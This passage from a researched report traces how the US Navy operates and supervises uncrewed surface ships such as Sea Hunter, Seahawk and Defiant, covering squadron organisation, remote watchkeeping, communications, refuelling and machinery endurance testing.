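The Office of Naval Research does not run a fleet, so the Navy needed another organization to operate Sea Hunter in the long term. It chose Surface Development Squadron One, a San Diego unit formed in 2019 to bring unusual new ships into service. According to Defense Daily's *Navy Moves Sea Hunter From ONR To SURFDEVRON One*, four offices signed an agreement on their responsibilities for the ship:

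- the Office of Naval Research, which gave it up
- the squadron, which took it over
- the Director of Surface Warfare, whose staff works out what the surface fleet needs
- the program office that buys uncrewed vessels

The squadron could now take Sea Hunter to sea, but it presumably still needed the other offices for a new sensor or a software change.

Seahawk went to the same squadron in 2021. The news site MilitaryLeak reported that Leidos and the Navy had drawn more than 300 lessons from Sea Hunter, and that the resulting upgrades included a "test operator control station". This was probably for a person supervising trials, like the cabin bolted onto Sea Hunter. If so, Leidos still expected to have people aboard, although it had re-engineered the ship to need fewer of them.

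### The control center on land

The best description of sailors supervising a large uncrewed ship from shore comes from a different program, Ghost Fleet Overlord, in which a Pentagon office fitted autonomy software to bigger vessels. One of them, Nomad, sailed 4,421 nautical miles, 98 percent of the way in autonomous mode. The U.S. Navy said sailors from Surface Development Squadron One handled "remote mission command and control" from an Unmanned Operations Center. Another Overlord ship, Ranger, had made a similar passage in October 2020. Both ships crossed the Panama Canal in manual mode.

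The 2 percent that Nomad did not sail autonomously was about 88 nautical miles. The canal, roughly 44 nautical miles long, accounts for about half of that, and harbors may account for much of the rest. SAIC had expected a similar division of the steering in its 2012 video.

On these passages, however, the shore watch had help from people on board. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's account of an Overlord ship's trip from the Gulf Coast to California mentions a crew on board, which steered through the canal while the sailors ashore kept control of the mission. The sailors ashore therefore had to follow a ship over thousands of miles and tell it where to go, but if a pump failed, someone on board could inspect it. ACTUV's remote supervisor was meant to manage without a crew on board.

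The Navy later planned a permanent base for this work. Warrior Maven, citing a Navy statement, described a site at Port Hueneme that would eventually house two Sea Hunter-type ships, four Overlord prototypes and one newer medium vessel.

### Division One and the 2023 deployment

On 13 May 2022 the Pacific Fleet's surface force established Unmanned Surface Vessel Division One under Commander Jeremiah Daley. Its vessels included Sea Hunter and Seahawk. The division was to experiment with uncrewed ships, argue for them within the fleet, and work out what sailors needed to know to operate and maintain them (Williams, 2022, *Navy Increases Unmanned Capabilities with Newly Established Unmanned Surface Division*). The development squadron kept overall responsibility for maintenance, training and staffing, as it did for the Zumwalt-class destroyers.

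Daley's division was therefore still learning the job when four of its ships crossed the Pacific in 2023. Seahawk had taken part in a Pacific Fleet exercise, Integrated Battle Problem 23.1, that May. Osborn, who runs a defense think tank, wrote that the four ships trained for war, visited allies including Japan, and performed a wide range of autonomous maneuvers. He named the Overlord ships Ranger and Mariner, and the other two were Sea Hunter and Seahawk.

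Osborn called this the first operational deployment of such ships. That description is generous, since the Navy still classed Sea Hunter and Seahawk as experimental more than two years later. The deployment was a long experiment in distant waters, which is useful because a supervisor in California can't quickly send an engineer to a ship in the western Pacific.

An "uncrewed" ship could still have people aboard in 2023, because the word describes the type of ship. The Overlord ships have room for a crew, and at least one had carried people to California. Ranger and Mariner very probably carried some across the Pacific. Even Sea Hunter and Seahawk would have needed somebody on deck to handle the lines whenever they tied up in port.

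In 2016, Littlefield wanted to explore using several uncrewed vessels together, and during this deployment the Navy had four at sea. The deployment would provide the first real evidence of how many ships a supervisor can manage if one watch team supervised all four, but little evidence if each ship had its own team or riders.

### The squadron at Port Hueneme

By July 2025 the four ships belonged to Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron One at Port Hueneme, according to *Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron One Holds Change of Command Ceremony* (Williams, 2025). The squadron is evidently Division One renamed, since that account also dates it to 2022. The Navy then created smaller divisions within the squadron.

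In January 2026 Captain Garrett Miller, commander of Surface Development Group One, told a conference that the Navy would form three new divisions the following week. He also said Sea Hunter and Seahawk would stop being experimental and deploy that year. Fletcher, who reported both announcements for Defense News, quoted him as saying that fully autonomous vessels require a "completely different mindset".

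*Commanders of Unmanned Surface Vessel Divisions 31,32,33 Assume Command* (Alfaro, 2026) places the new divisions under Squadron Three in San Diego. They were not for Sea Hunter and Seahawk. *Midshipmen Earn Elite ‘Blue Chip’ Assignments* (Xie, 2025) mentions that the squadron operates small craft called Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC). ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that Division 32 used one in a live-fire strike on a decommissioned warship that summer.

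A photo caption in Davidson (2026), *USVRON-1 earns second consecutive Unit Tactics Award*, describes Divisions 12 and 13 training in San Diego Bay in May 2025 and labels both "Sea Hunter". The caption in the military's own copy of the story, DVIDS's *USVRON-1 earns second consecutive Unit Tactics Award* (2026), names the two ships as Seahawk and Sea Hunter. One of the "Sea Hunter" labels is probably a mistake, and Division 13 probably had Seahawk.

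| Unit | Established | Commander | Vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squadron One, Port Hueneme | 2022 | Cmdr. Sophia Haberman from March 2024; Cmdr. Timothy Boston from June 2025 | Sea Hunter, Seahawk, Ranger, Mariner |
| Division 11 | January 2025 | Lt. Miles Graham; Lt. Brian Wisbauer from March 2026 | Overlord ships |
| Division 12 | By May 2025 | Lt. Cmdr. Chris Rodman; Lt. Cyrus Eradi from May 2026 | Sea Hunter, and at times Ranger |
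| Division 13 | By May 2025 | Not named in the captions | Probably Seahawk |
| Divisions 31, 32 and 33 (Squadron Three, San Diego) | January 2026 | Lts. Konstantine Glaros, Sarah Weinstein and Joseph Gruber | Small craft |

#### How many people, and on what watch?

In March 2026 Boston said that Squadron One had 145 sailors. Keeping two people watching each of four ships around the clock takes 24 people a day in eight-hour shifts, so the squadron had enough sailors to watch all of its ships at once continuously, though it may not have done so. Its announcements of awards and changes of command do not give the size of a watch, its hours or the number of ships each person supervised.

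The total comes to about 36 sailors per ship, compared with a crew of about 28 on each of the Navy's small Cyclone-class patrol boats. The comparison is a little unfair, because the squadron also tested payloads and software, worked out tactics, and supported the trials of Defiant, a later DARPA ship with no accommodation for people. A larger fleet could share those tasks among many more ships. But as of 2026, the Navy still needed people for the work and had moved them ashore.

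#### Who the operators are

Two of the junior officers were Ensigns Patrick Close and Andrew Xie, the first to complete a twelve-month tour in a new career path for officers who specialize in uncrewed vessels. In *First SWO U Officers set to bring unmanned expertise to the Fleet*, Davidson (2026) lists their duties as supporting operations, exercises and "mission planning afloat", leading sailors, and dealing with companies and program offices. They left with a formal qualification in uncrewed surface systems.

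After that tour, the two went to the basic course for new division officers and then to their first warship, where they would qualify in surface warfare. They had therefore worked with uncrewed ships before learning to run a watch on a crewed one. This might have helped them learn the software, but their inexperience in ship handling would have been a weakness when answering a freighter on the radio or judging whether the path planner had misinterpreted a crossing. The squadron may well have given those tasks to more experienced people.

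Tours also last only twelve months, so the people who know how a ship behaves soon leave. These officers alternate between conventional warships and uncrewed units in later tours, so some should return with the missing experience.

### Who commands a ship with nobody aboard?

A crewed warship has a commanding officer who lives aboard and is responsible for whatever happens to it. For the uncrewed ships, the Navy put an officer in command of a division, whose sailors operated one or more vessels. Rodman's team, for example, ran both Ranger and Sea Hunter, according to *Commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour* (Davidson, 2026).

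These are junior commands, held mostly by lieutenants, who are two ranks below the commander who would normally have a destroyer. Eradi came to Division 12 after serving as a destroyer's fire control officer. Officially, a division commander develops tactics and procedures for uncrewed vessels. *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 11 holds change of command ceremony* (Davidson, 2026) uses the same description for the Overlord division. That role sounds more like the work of a test unit than command of a ship.

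The gap between commanders at Division 12 in early 2026 shows how far the two have separated. Rodman gave up command on 13 February, and Eradi took over 15 weeks later, on 29 May. *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 Holds Assumption of Command Ceremony* (Davidson, 2026) calls this an assumption of command. At Division 11, by contrast, Wisbauer had directly relieved Graham. Boston or an acting officer presumably oversaw Division 12 in between. A ship tied up in San Diego with nobody aboard could go that long without a permanent captain, but a crewed warship hardly would.

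Sea Hunter may not qualify as a warship under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires a warship to be under the command of a commissioned officer and have a crew under military discipline. The United States has not ratified the convention but follows most of it as customary law. A lieutenant in Port Hueneme meets the first condition reasonably well, but the second is harder to meet with nobody aboard, unless the sailors at the console count as the crew. Warships are immune from other states' jurisdiction, so a foreign coast guard that found Sea Hunter drifting might dispute its status. The Navy could reply that the ship is immune anyway as government property on noncommercial service.

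COLREGS raise a similar problem. Under Rule 2, the owner, master and crew all remain responsible for the consequences of neglecting the rules. If Sea Hunter hit a fishing boat, an investigator would want to know whether the person on watch should have intervened, and whether the division commander had set up a watch capable of doing so. With sparse supervision, perhaps nobody could have intervened in time. Responsibility would then shift toward the people who decided that the software was fit to sail alone, including the program office, Leidos and the division.

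### What changed in April 2026

Sailors had operated Seahawk for about five years before the fleet formally received it. It was still a prototype when it left Point Loma in San Diego on 6 August 2025. Squadron One was then operating it jointly with the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, a Navy engineering laboratory, according to a Navy caption cited in OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026). At a ceremony at the laboratory on 14 April 2026, the Navy moved the ship from an experimental role with the acquisition community to the operational fleet. Eshleman's *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony* (2026) records that Rear Admiral Christopher Alexander, who leads the integration of uncrewed systems for the Pacific surface force, presided.

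The move to fleet control probably changed who could assign work to the sailors at the console, though the sailors themselves could have stayed the same. While a ship belongs to the acquisition community, its schedule follows the test program, and a fleet commander has to ask for it. Once the fleet has it, an operational commander can send it where the fleet needs it. Miller had promised that both medium ships would come under fleet control during the year.

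### Sea Hunter at RIMPAC 2026

That summer Sea Hunter joined Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a large multinational naval exercise around Hawaii. Leidos (2026) announced on 8 September that the ship had been the only medium uncrewed surface vessel there. The company claimed that Sea Hunter had demonstrated autonomous surveillance and worked both alone and as part of a larger naval force. Defense Daily's *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group* (2026) dates the start of the exercise to 24 June, less than four weeks after Eradi took over the division that had been running Sea Hunter.

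Leidos also reported that Sea Hunter operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego, the return leg of the 2018 voyage. The direct distance is around 2,250 nautical miles. Leidos may have written "more than 2,000" because a person steered near the harbors, as the crew of Nomad did in the canal, or it may have rounded the number.

The 2026 announcement does not mention an escort, a rider, a supervisor or a boarding. This is weak evidence that there were none, because Leidos also left the engine repair out of its first account of the 2018 voyage. If nobody followed the ship or rode in it, the crossing is the best evidence so far for supervision from a distance, but if it had an escort, as in 2018, it adds little to what the Navy already knew.

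#### A doubtful report about the Roosevelt's crew

*Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), a Bloomberg report from October carried by The Straits Times, cites a September release from Leidos for the claim that personnel of the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt operated Seahawk during RIMPAC. If this were right, a warship's crew, and not only specialists from Port Hueneme, would have supervised one of these vessels.

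Bloomberg's claim does not match what Leidos announced on 8 September. The company said Sea Hunter was at RIMPAC and was the only vessel of its class there, which implies that Seahawk was absent. It mentioned the Roosevelt's strike group separately and did not say who operated Seahawk. Bloomberg may have merged the two items. Unless another statement from Leidos supports it, the claim is weak evidence that a carrier's own crew has supervised either ship.

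### Seahawk and the carrier strike group

A carrier strike group consists of an aircraft carrier and the warships that protect it. The Navy had spent months preparing Seahawk to join one, and in April 2026 an oiler refueled the vessel at sea off California as part of that preparation, as Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment* (2026) reported.

The published dates for the deployment do not agree:

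- **8 September.** Leidos announced that Seahawk "is operating" alongside the Roosevelt's group, as the first medium uncrewed vessel to deploy operationally with a carrier strike group.
- **Late September.** Bloomberg gave this as the time when the carrier left San Diego for the Middle East. Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) gave the same date, perhaps taking it from Bloomberg.
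- **8 October.** The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* named this as the day the Roosevelt got under way.

Leidos probably gave the date it did because it counted preparations as part of the deployment. Strike groups train together before they leave, and in September the Navy released pictures of Seahawk practicing refueling with the destroyer Chafee. The other two dates could both be right if the carrier went out in late September, came back and left again on 8 October, but no report describes that. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao confirmed the deployment at an Army conference on 14 October, but press reports don't quote him giving a date.

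Seahawk's next movements are harder to establish. By late October the Roosevelt was in the Pacific for Keen Sword, an exercise with Japan's forces. OKDIARIO noted that the Navy's photo captions from the carrier did not mention Seahawk. The ship may have been over the horizon from the photographers, or with another part of the group. On 29 October, Seck (2026) reported in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* that the Navy's second most senior officer had explained what such vessels could add to the fleet.

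Cao called Seahawk a "force multiplier" and asked his audience to "imagine having more guns out there", but Leidos has not announced any guns on the ship. The Maritime Executive noted that Seahawk was unarmed when Leidos delivered it in 2021, and that nobody had released its configuration for this voyage. If the Navy has armed it since then, the supervisor's job has become much more serious, because the public rules for the ship's behavior cover only navigation.

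### What a supervisor nearby changes

DARPA had always allowed for a supervisor at sea. Leidos says Seahawk now works inside the strike group's "communications, command-and-control and operational framework", but does not say whether the console is on a warship in the group or still on land. Squadron One's sailors had joined strike group exercises with their vessels, so a few of them could plausibly have sailed with the Roosevelt's group.

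In that case the link is much shorter. Two ships can communicate directly by radio at up to about 21 nautical miles if one antenna is 100 feet above the water and the other is at 50 feet. An aircraft at 10,000 feet could relay the signal out to about 130 nautical miles, and a carrier has plenty of aircraft. Both links work without a satellite and could carry much more data than a satellite connection, enough for live radar and video.

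The supervisor also needs less time to understand a problem. In the earlier example of two ships meeting head-on, a supervisor on land needed 13 minutes to give an order and missed a six-minute deadline. A watch officer on a destroyer a few miles away already has the freighter on radar and may be able to see it from the bridge. If that officer takes one minute to understand the situation and another to enter an order, four minutes remain. The officer can answer the freighter's radio call directly, as a mariner in the same waters.

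A commander who wants Seahawk to investigate a contact can also have the order sent within minutes and see the result on the same screens as everyone else in the group. This is probably the main attraction for the Navy, because a sensor ship is more useful to a strike group if it goes where the group currently needs it.

Sailing in a group makes Seahawk less independent, because ships in a group change course together, for example when the carrier turns into the wind to launch aircraft. If Seahawk needs an order for every turn, its supervisor gives orders many times a day, and the supervision is no longer sparse in Littlefield's sense. Software that could hold Seahawk's position relative to another ship would avoid this, since a single order such as "stay five miles off the carrier's port side" would cover a whole day of turns. Leidos's list of Seahawk's capabilities does not include this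 ability.

The group may also leave Seahawk behind. If the carrier makes 20 knots and Seahawk stays at Sea Hunter's cruising speed of 10, the gap between them grows by 10 nautical miles every hour. If they started side by side, they would lose their direct radio link after about two hours. Seahawk can go faster, but it burns more fuel. The Navy might therefore station it well away from the carrier, where it would again need a satellite or an aircraft to relay its orders.

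In a war, the short link could disappear at any time. An enemy can locate ships by their radio transmissions, so a strike group sometimes stops transmitting altogether. Seahawk would then have to continue on its last orders until someone transmitted to it again. The link would be intermittent, like the one of 2010, but this time because the Navy had chosen to stop transmitting.

In ordinary Navy practice, the admiral in charge of a strike group decides what its ships do, while their home organizations provide trained people and working equipment. Under that arrangement, the admiral's staff gives Seahawk its missions, and sailors from Squadron One operate it for them. This complicates command, because the admiral can order the ship into danger, but the people who know what its software can handle answer to a commander in Port Hueneme.

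### Backup links and keep-out zones

Leidos lists "communications failover and remote control" among Seahawk's capabilities and says the ship maintains control through alternate communications paths. Failover means switching automatically to a backup. Typically, each end of a link sends a short signal at regular intervals. If several in a row fail to arrive, the software tries the next path, such as a second satellite service or a direct radio. Leidos did not publish which paths Seahawk has or how quickly it switches.

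A backup link can greatly reduce downtime. Suppose the main link works 95 percent of the time and the backup works 90 percent of the time. The main link alone is down for 72 minutes a day. If the two fail independently, both are down together only 0.5 percent of the time, or about seven minutes a day.

But failures at sea are often not independent. A loss of electrical power would disable every radio aboard, and an enemy who jams one link will try to jam the others. Leidos does not explain what Seahawk does when every communication path fails, a question DARPA left open for Sea Hunter.

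The words "remote control" in the same item suggest that a person can still steer Seahawk directly over these links, as DARPA allowed on ACTUV. According to Leidos, Seahawk has also followed a set of waypoints without GPS and stayed on track when the signal returned. The company gave neither the distance nor the position error. Errors grow with time, so an hour without GPS is a much easier test than a week.

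Seahawk also steers itself around areas that a person has marked as closed, which Leidos calls Keep Out Zones. These suit sparse supervision because a supervisor can draw the limits once and need not check whether the ship is about to cross them. A strike group could close off the water around the carrier during flight operations, and a fleet commander worried about political consequences could close off a foreign state's territorial sea, which reaches 12 nautical miles from the coast.

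The zones can conflict with COLREGS, however. Suppose Seahawk has a closed area just to starboard when a freighter approaches from that side. The normal turn to starboard would take Seahawk into the zone. Slowing down might solve the problem if the software starts early enough. Otherwise it has to enter the zone or break COLREGS. The ship must stay out if the zone is shallow water, but most mariners would cross a line drawn for political reasons to avoid a collision. Leidos lists both capabilities without stating which takes priority, or whether the supervisor can set a different priority for each zone.

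## Running for months with nobody aboard

A supervisor ashore can order an uncrewed ship by satellite to slow down or turn for home, but cannot change a filter. On a crewed ship, engineers do small maintenance jobs like this every day, and the captain rarely hears about them. The designers of an uncrewed ship have to make sure that nobody needs to do these jobs until the ship is back in port.

If a fuel filter clogs after 500 hours, an engine that runs throughout a 70-day mission, or 1,680 hours, needs four filters. The designers can install all four, with valves that switch to a fresh one when the pressure shows that the old one is clogging. They can also alternate between two engines, which halves the hours on each. Either option makes the ship heavier or more complicated, and the valves can stick. They face the same choice with oil, pumps, belts and seawater strainers. If the designers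 get it wrong, the ship has to signal for help, which must come by boat.

### The premise and the ship Leidos built

DARPA's premise was that nobody would step aboard ACTUV during the operating cycle, and it expected this to produce a better ship. In the 2011 notice, DARPA linked the premise to "beyond state-of-the-art platform performance characteristics". A ship without a crew needs no bunks, galley or drinking water, and it can roll in ways that would injure people on board.

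Sea Hunter only partly followed this premise. It had no living quarters, but the designers left permanent space inside the hull for people to do maintenance. Leidos then added the cockpit and handrails for test riders, and engineers boarded during the Hawaii voyage to restart an engine. The cockpit was removable, so it did not rule out sailing without people later.

DARPA's *No Manning Required, Ship (NOMARS)* (2020) invited companies to design a successor to Sea Hunter. It credited Sea Hunter with showing that software could make the decisions needed to navigate a ship. But it called the endurance of current and near-term uncrewed vessels limited, mainly because people had to maintain them frequently, at sea or in port. These vessels still provided access to the machinery, improvised quarters for maintenance crews, climate control, lighting, displays and safety equipment.

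DARPA was making the case for a new program, so it had a reason to stress the shortcomings of existing ships. But the class of vessel it criticized included its own prototype, which makes the criticism more credible.

### Fuel endurance and time between repairs

Littlefield's notional mission lasted 70 days, while other accounts say Sea Hunter can go 30 to 90 days without resupply. These figures could all be right, depending on how much the ship loiters. DTR's *Seahawk USV in at-sea milestone* (2026) gives Seahawk a range of 10,000 nautical miles, which is also the usual figure for Sea Hunter. Covering that distance at 12 knots takes just under 35 days. If the ship uses 14,000 gallons of fuel in that time, it burns about 17 gallons an hour. To last 70 days on the same fuel, it must average about eight.

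None of these figures measures how long the ship can go without repairs. Fuel use is fairly predictable, but breakdowns are partly a matter of chance. If faults that need human hands occur at random, at a constant average rate, then:

**chance of no such fault = e^(−mission length ÷ average time between faults)**

A ship that needs hands-on help every 70 days on average has only a 37 percent chance of completing a 70-day mission without any. For a 90 percent chance, the average interval has to be about 664 days. At the Hawaii voyage's rate of one known fault in about 20 days, the chance would be very roughly 3 percent.

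### The longest run without a boarding

The clearest example is a much smaller craft, the T38 Devil Ray, which is about 38 feet long. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports that one operated off California for 192 hours with nobody aboard and no chase boat or escort. It went about 400 nautical miles out into the Pacific, held its position for an extended period and returned by itself. A round trip of about 800 nautical miles in eight days averages only about four knots, which is probably easier on the engines than steady cruising.

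Shephard Media called the run a record, although Sea Hunter's return from Hawaii in 2018 had taken ten days. That voyage may not have counted because of the escort or the short boardings, some of which may have happened on the way home.

Sea Hunter's return from Hawaii in 2026 might have lasted longer than the T38's run, but Leidos did not say how long it took. Covering 2,000 nautical miles takes eight days and eight hours at 10 knots, but less than seven days at 12.

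| Run | Duration | People aboard | Escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Hunter, Pearl Harbor to San Diego, 2018 | 10 days | Possibly, for short boardings | Probably |
| Defiant, Washington State to California, 2025 | 5 days | None reported | Not stated |
| T38, off California, reported May 2026 | 8 days | No | No |
| Sea Hunter, Pearl Harbor to San Diego, 2026 | A little over 8 days at 10 knots | Not stated | Not stated |

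The longest documented run that clearly had no people aboard and no escort lasted eight days, about a ninth as long as Littlefield's mission. The Navy may have made longer runs of this kind without announcing them, for example during the 2023 Pacific deployment.

### Seahawk's re-engineered systems

The Office of Naval Research ordered Seahawk from Leidos in December 2017 for about $35.5 million, giving the company a chance to improve the machinery. Leidos kept the trimaran hull and reworked the systems inside. MilitaryLeak names only three upgrades based on the more than 300 lessons from Sea Hunter: the test operators' control station, the electrical systems and a mounting system for payloads.

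The electrical work probably matters most for endurance, because the engines' controls, the computers and the radios all need power. Leidos had not published the list of lessons, so it is unclear how many of them concerned machinery or which faults the new systems were meant to prevent.

When Leidos delivered Seahawk in 2021, Dan Brintzinghoffer, then the company's vice president for maritime solutions, told reporters that every mechanical and electrical system was "designed to run for months at a time without maintenance or a crew", according to The Maritime Executive in 2026. This describes what Leidos intended. Showing that the ship can do it would require a log of running hours and repairs, and the Navy has not released one.

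In *Uncrewed Maritime Systems*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the Navy's planned investments in uncrewed vessels, its management of them and its approach to prototyping, including four medium and large prototype efforts. GAO followed this with a classified report in March 2025. In its public summary of June 2026, GAO described inefficiency and confusion because the Navy had not formally settled who was responsible for what. If GAO collected breakdown rates for the ships, they are most likely in the classified report.

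### Thirty days on a test stand

Congress wanted proof that engines could run unattended before the Navy developed large uncrewed ships. The defense act for 2021 required a demonstration of 720 hours (30 days) of continuous running, during which nobody could repair the equipment or do routine maintenance. The Navy reported that the first test also included 100 hours of running beforehand.

According to the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, six teams had passed by the end of 2024 (*U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program*, 2024).

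| Team | Equipment | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Bollinger and Carter Machinery | Caterpillar 3512C, 1,550 kW | Chesapeake, Virginia |
| Fincantieri Marinette Marine and Carter Machinery | Caterpillar 3516, 2,300 kW | Chesapeake, Virginia |
| Gibbs & Cox and Southwest Research Institute | Cummins QSK95 with an ABB generator | San Antonio, Texas |
| Huntington Ingalls and the U.S. Coast Guard | MTU 20V 4000 M93L | Not given |
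| L3Harris | Cummins QSK60 and a QSM11 generator set | Camden, New Jersey |
| Austal USA and Precise Power Systems | MTU 8V4000M24S | Tooele, Utah |

These tests provide the best public data on machinery for uncrewed ships, because their rules were strict and the Navy's program offices oversaw at least the final one. NAVSEA concluded that propulsion systems were mature enough to power an uncrewed ship for 30 days without maintenance. It presented the tested engines as candidates for future ships and did not mention the engines in Sea Hunter or Seahawk.

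An engine on a test stand in Utah also faces much milder conditions than one in the Pacific. It does not roll, take in salt air or draw in sediment that rough seas have stirred up in the fuel tank.

One pass is weak statistical evidence, too. By the formula above, an engine that breaks down every 30 days on average would pass a 30-day test 37 percent of the time, and one that breaks down every ten days would pass about one time in 20. It would help to know how many attempts each team needed. The Utah testing took 78 days, from 19 June to 5 September, for a 30-day demonstration. Setup and preliminary runs may account for the difference, but NAVSEA did not say whether an earlier attempt had failed.

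Congress replaced the rule in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) reproduces the new text, which covers both medium and large vessels. The Navy can now award a construction contract before the test, but the contract must require the test. The Navy may not accept a ship until it has certified that the test succeeded. Until then, it must hold back at least 20 percent of the contract financing, or 10 percent for a small business.

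According to a summary in Seapower of the House committee's bill, the change was meant to bring in more companies. A smaller firm can now win a contract before paying for the test. But the taxpayer takes more risk, because the Navy may not find out that the machinery is unreliable until it has paid for most of the ship.

The 720-hour test covers the main propulsion system, including its fuel and lubricating oil, and the electrical system. It can take place on land. It does not have to include the steering gear, radars or satellite antenna, although a failure in any of them could end a mission. The test's 720 hours equal 30 days, less than half of the 70 days that DARPA had in mind for ACTUV.

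### Who connects the hose?

Seahawk needs fuel more often when it sails with a carrier strike group, because the group moves faster than a ship patrolling alone. As a rough rule, the fuel a ship burns per mile rises with the square of its speed. If Seahawk can cover 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots, it can cover about 5,600 at 16 knots, which takes about 15 days. The rule is less reliable for a trimaran than for an ordinary hull, but the effect is large.

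Captain Garrett Miller told a conference in April that refueling was practiced before the 2026 deployment because the ship had to keep up with the group, Naval News reported.

The Navy used the astern method, in which the receiving ship follows the supplier and takes fuel through a hose from the supplier's stern. In the April trial, the oiler Guadalupe passed Seahawk about 2,600 liters, according to DTR. That is roughly 690 gallons, or 5 percent of a full load, enough for about 500 nautical miles at 12 knots. The Navy was evidently only testing the connection.

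The destroyer Chafee repeated the exercise on 11 September. Barrett (2026) states in *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling* that the method requires putting people aboard Seahawk. The Navy photograph with the article shows sailors handling lines on the destroyer, but not how many people were aboard Seahawk. Someone on the receiving ship normally has to catch the line, haul in the hose, connect it and release it.

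DARPA had already criticized this way of refueling in a 2024 report that Barrett quotes, warning that taking people to an uncrewed vessel can be dangerous in rough seas or high winds. The designers must also make the vessel safe for people, even if they stay only briefly, so a ship that needs deckhands every two weeks also needs handrails, a non-slip deck and a safe place to stand.

These visits would also make Seahawk's reliability harder to judge. Sailors who come aboard to connect a hose can also check the engines and change a filter. Spending months with a strike group will not prove that Seahawk's machinery can run that long untouched, unless the Navy also reports what work people did on board.

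The Navy has been working on a way to refuel smaller craft without deckhands. On 11 August 2026, it tested a towed device off Virginia that a T38 boat approached from behind. Seapower's *Naval Warfare Center Showcases Unmanned Refueling at Sea* (2026) reports that the device repeatedly captured, refueled and released the boat, and that the team went from concept to testing in seven months. A 145-ton ship would put much larger forces on such a connection.

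### NOMARS, a ship with no room for people

DARPA launched NOMARS (No Manning Required Ship) in February 2020, two years after it handed over Sea Hunter. It made the old premise stricter by requiring designers to make no provision for human presence, access or operation at sea. All repairs would wait until the ship returned to a depot. In 2022 DARPA chose the contractor Serco over Leidos's ship design subsidiary, Gibbs & Cox, to build the demonstrator.

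The imagined mission was also much longer than ACTUV's. A NOMARS ship would travel at least 2,000 nautical miles to its station at 10 knots or more. It would stay at sea for 12 months, holding its position for days or weeks at a time, and then return. DARPA wanted at least 30 days of station-keeping between refuelings, so a year-long mission might involve about a dozen refuelings, all with nobody aboard.

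Serco's ship, Defiant, has no berths, galley, passageways or life-support systems. Greg Avicola, DARPA's program manager, said at the christening in August 2025 that the hull is only as wide as the largest piece of equipment requires, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*.

Defiant was designed without space for people, but it is much larger than the 100-ton class DARPA had asked for. It is 180 feet long and weighs 240 metric tons without fuel, far more than Sea Hunter with full tanks. The two ships carry different equipment, so comparing them is not a fair measure of how much space for people adds to a ship's size. But the reduction in size that DARPA expects from leaving people out is still hard for outsiders to see.

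#### Tolerating faults without repair

In Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant*, Ryan Maatta, a marine engineering manager at Serco, gave the design goal as 90 percent reliability at sea for a year. If that means a 90 percent chance of completing the year, the formula requires an average of about nine and a half years between faults that end the mission. Engineers can't expect every pump and sensor to be that reliable, so the ship has to keep going after many of them have failed.

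DARPA suggested replacing a few large engines with many small ones. If each engine has an 80 percent chance of lasting the whole mission, a ship with one engine has the same chance of getting home under power. With four smaller engines, any two of which are enough to cruise on, the chance rises to about 97 percent. The ship loses speed with each failure but remains useful, which engineers call graceful degradation.

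A single problem can disable all the spare engines, just as one can disable all of Seahawk's backup radio links. Contaminated fuel or a wrong software setting, like the one that shut down Sea Hunter's engine, could stop all four engines within hours. The designers therefore also have to keep the engines' fuel supplies and controls separate, or the extra engines will add less protection than expected from the numbers.

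DARPA also asked for a network of sensors that would help the ship adapt to its own wear. If a generator bearing starts running hot five months before the ship is due home, the software could shift some of that generator's load to the others. The aim is to save the remaining capacity for the most important tasks. BEAM and SHINE already diagnosed faults on ACTUV, but this software has to ration the use of the ship's machinery over a year.

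DARPA still allowed for people to monitor the ship remotely and help it diagnose faults and plan around them. It wanted this support to use as little bandwidth as possible and to tolerate periods with no communications. The supervisor can be as distant as on ACTUV, but cannot send an engineer when the ship reports a fault.

Congress and the Navy have both moved toward ships designed to run with nobody aboard. The December 2025 law barred the Navy from contracting for the first batch of its planned Modular Attack Surface Craft until it certified that the vessels would have no human support systems. Captain Matt Lewis, who managed the Navy's uncrewed ship programs, had already complained that carrying people "creates a lot of other requirements and cost and complications", as Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option* (2025) reports. But Gassler and Trinque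 told the Senate in April 2026 that the Navy had canceled that competition (*Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). Because the ban names the canceled program, it may not apply to its replacement. The 720-hour rule should still apply, because it covers all medium and large uncrewed vessels.

### Defiant at sea

DARPA planned a demonstration of Defiant lasting several months, starting in spring 2025. The ship reached the Pacific on 4 September. It sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Port Angeles, Washington, to Port Hueneme in five days, averaging about nine knots.

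With nobody aboard, Defiant received water through a refueling probe during a week at Port Hueneme. The supplying vessel's crew passed a line across, the probe connected and the pumps started. DARPA had tried the equipment in 2024 on two Overlord ships, with a receiving station on Ranger and a refueling station on Mariner. People still work on the supplying ship, which suits the Navy because its oilers already have crews. Water is a sensible substitute for fuel in a first attempt because a leak would do no harm, but DARPA has not announced a fuel transfer to Defiant.

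The ship also came close to 20 knots, just short of the sprint speed in the 2020 solicitation. Its software took it in and out of the harbor and docked it several times. SAIC had expected a person to steer ACTUV in harbor, so this is an advance on the earlier concept.

Defiant then sailed another 1,000 nautical miles and returned to Long Beach at the end of September, after less than four weeks away, including the stop at Port Hueneme. Over the winter, engineers made several changes to improve its "reliability and robustness", in DARPA's words. It returned to the water in February 2026, and by 27 March it was in final acceptance trials for new navigation and machinery control software. DARPA did not explain which parts had given trouble. Prototypes are built to find such problems, but Defiant is still far from a 12-month mission.

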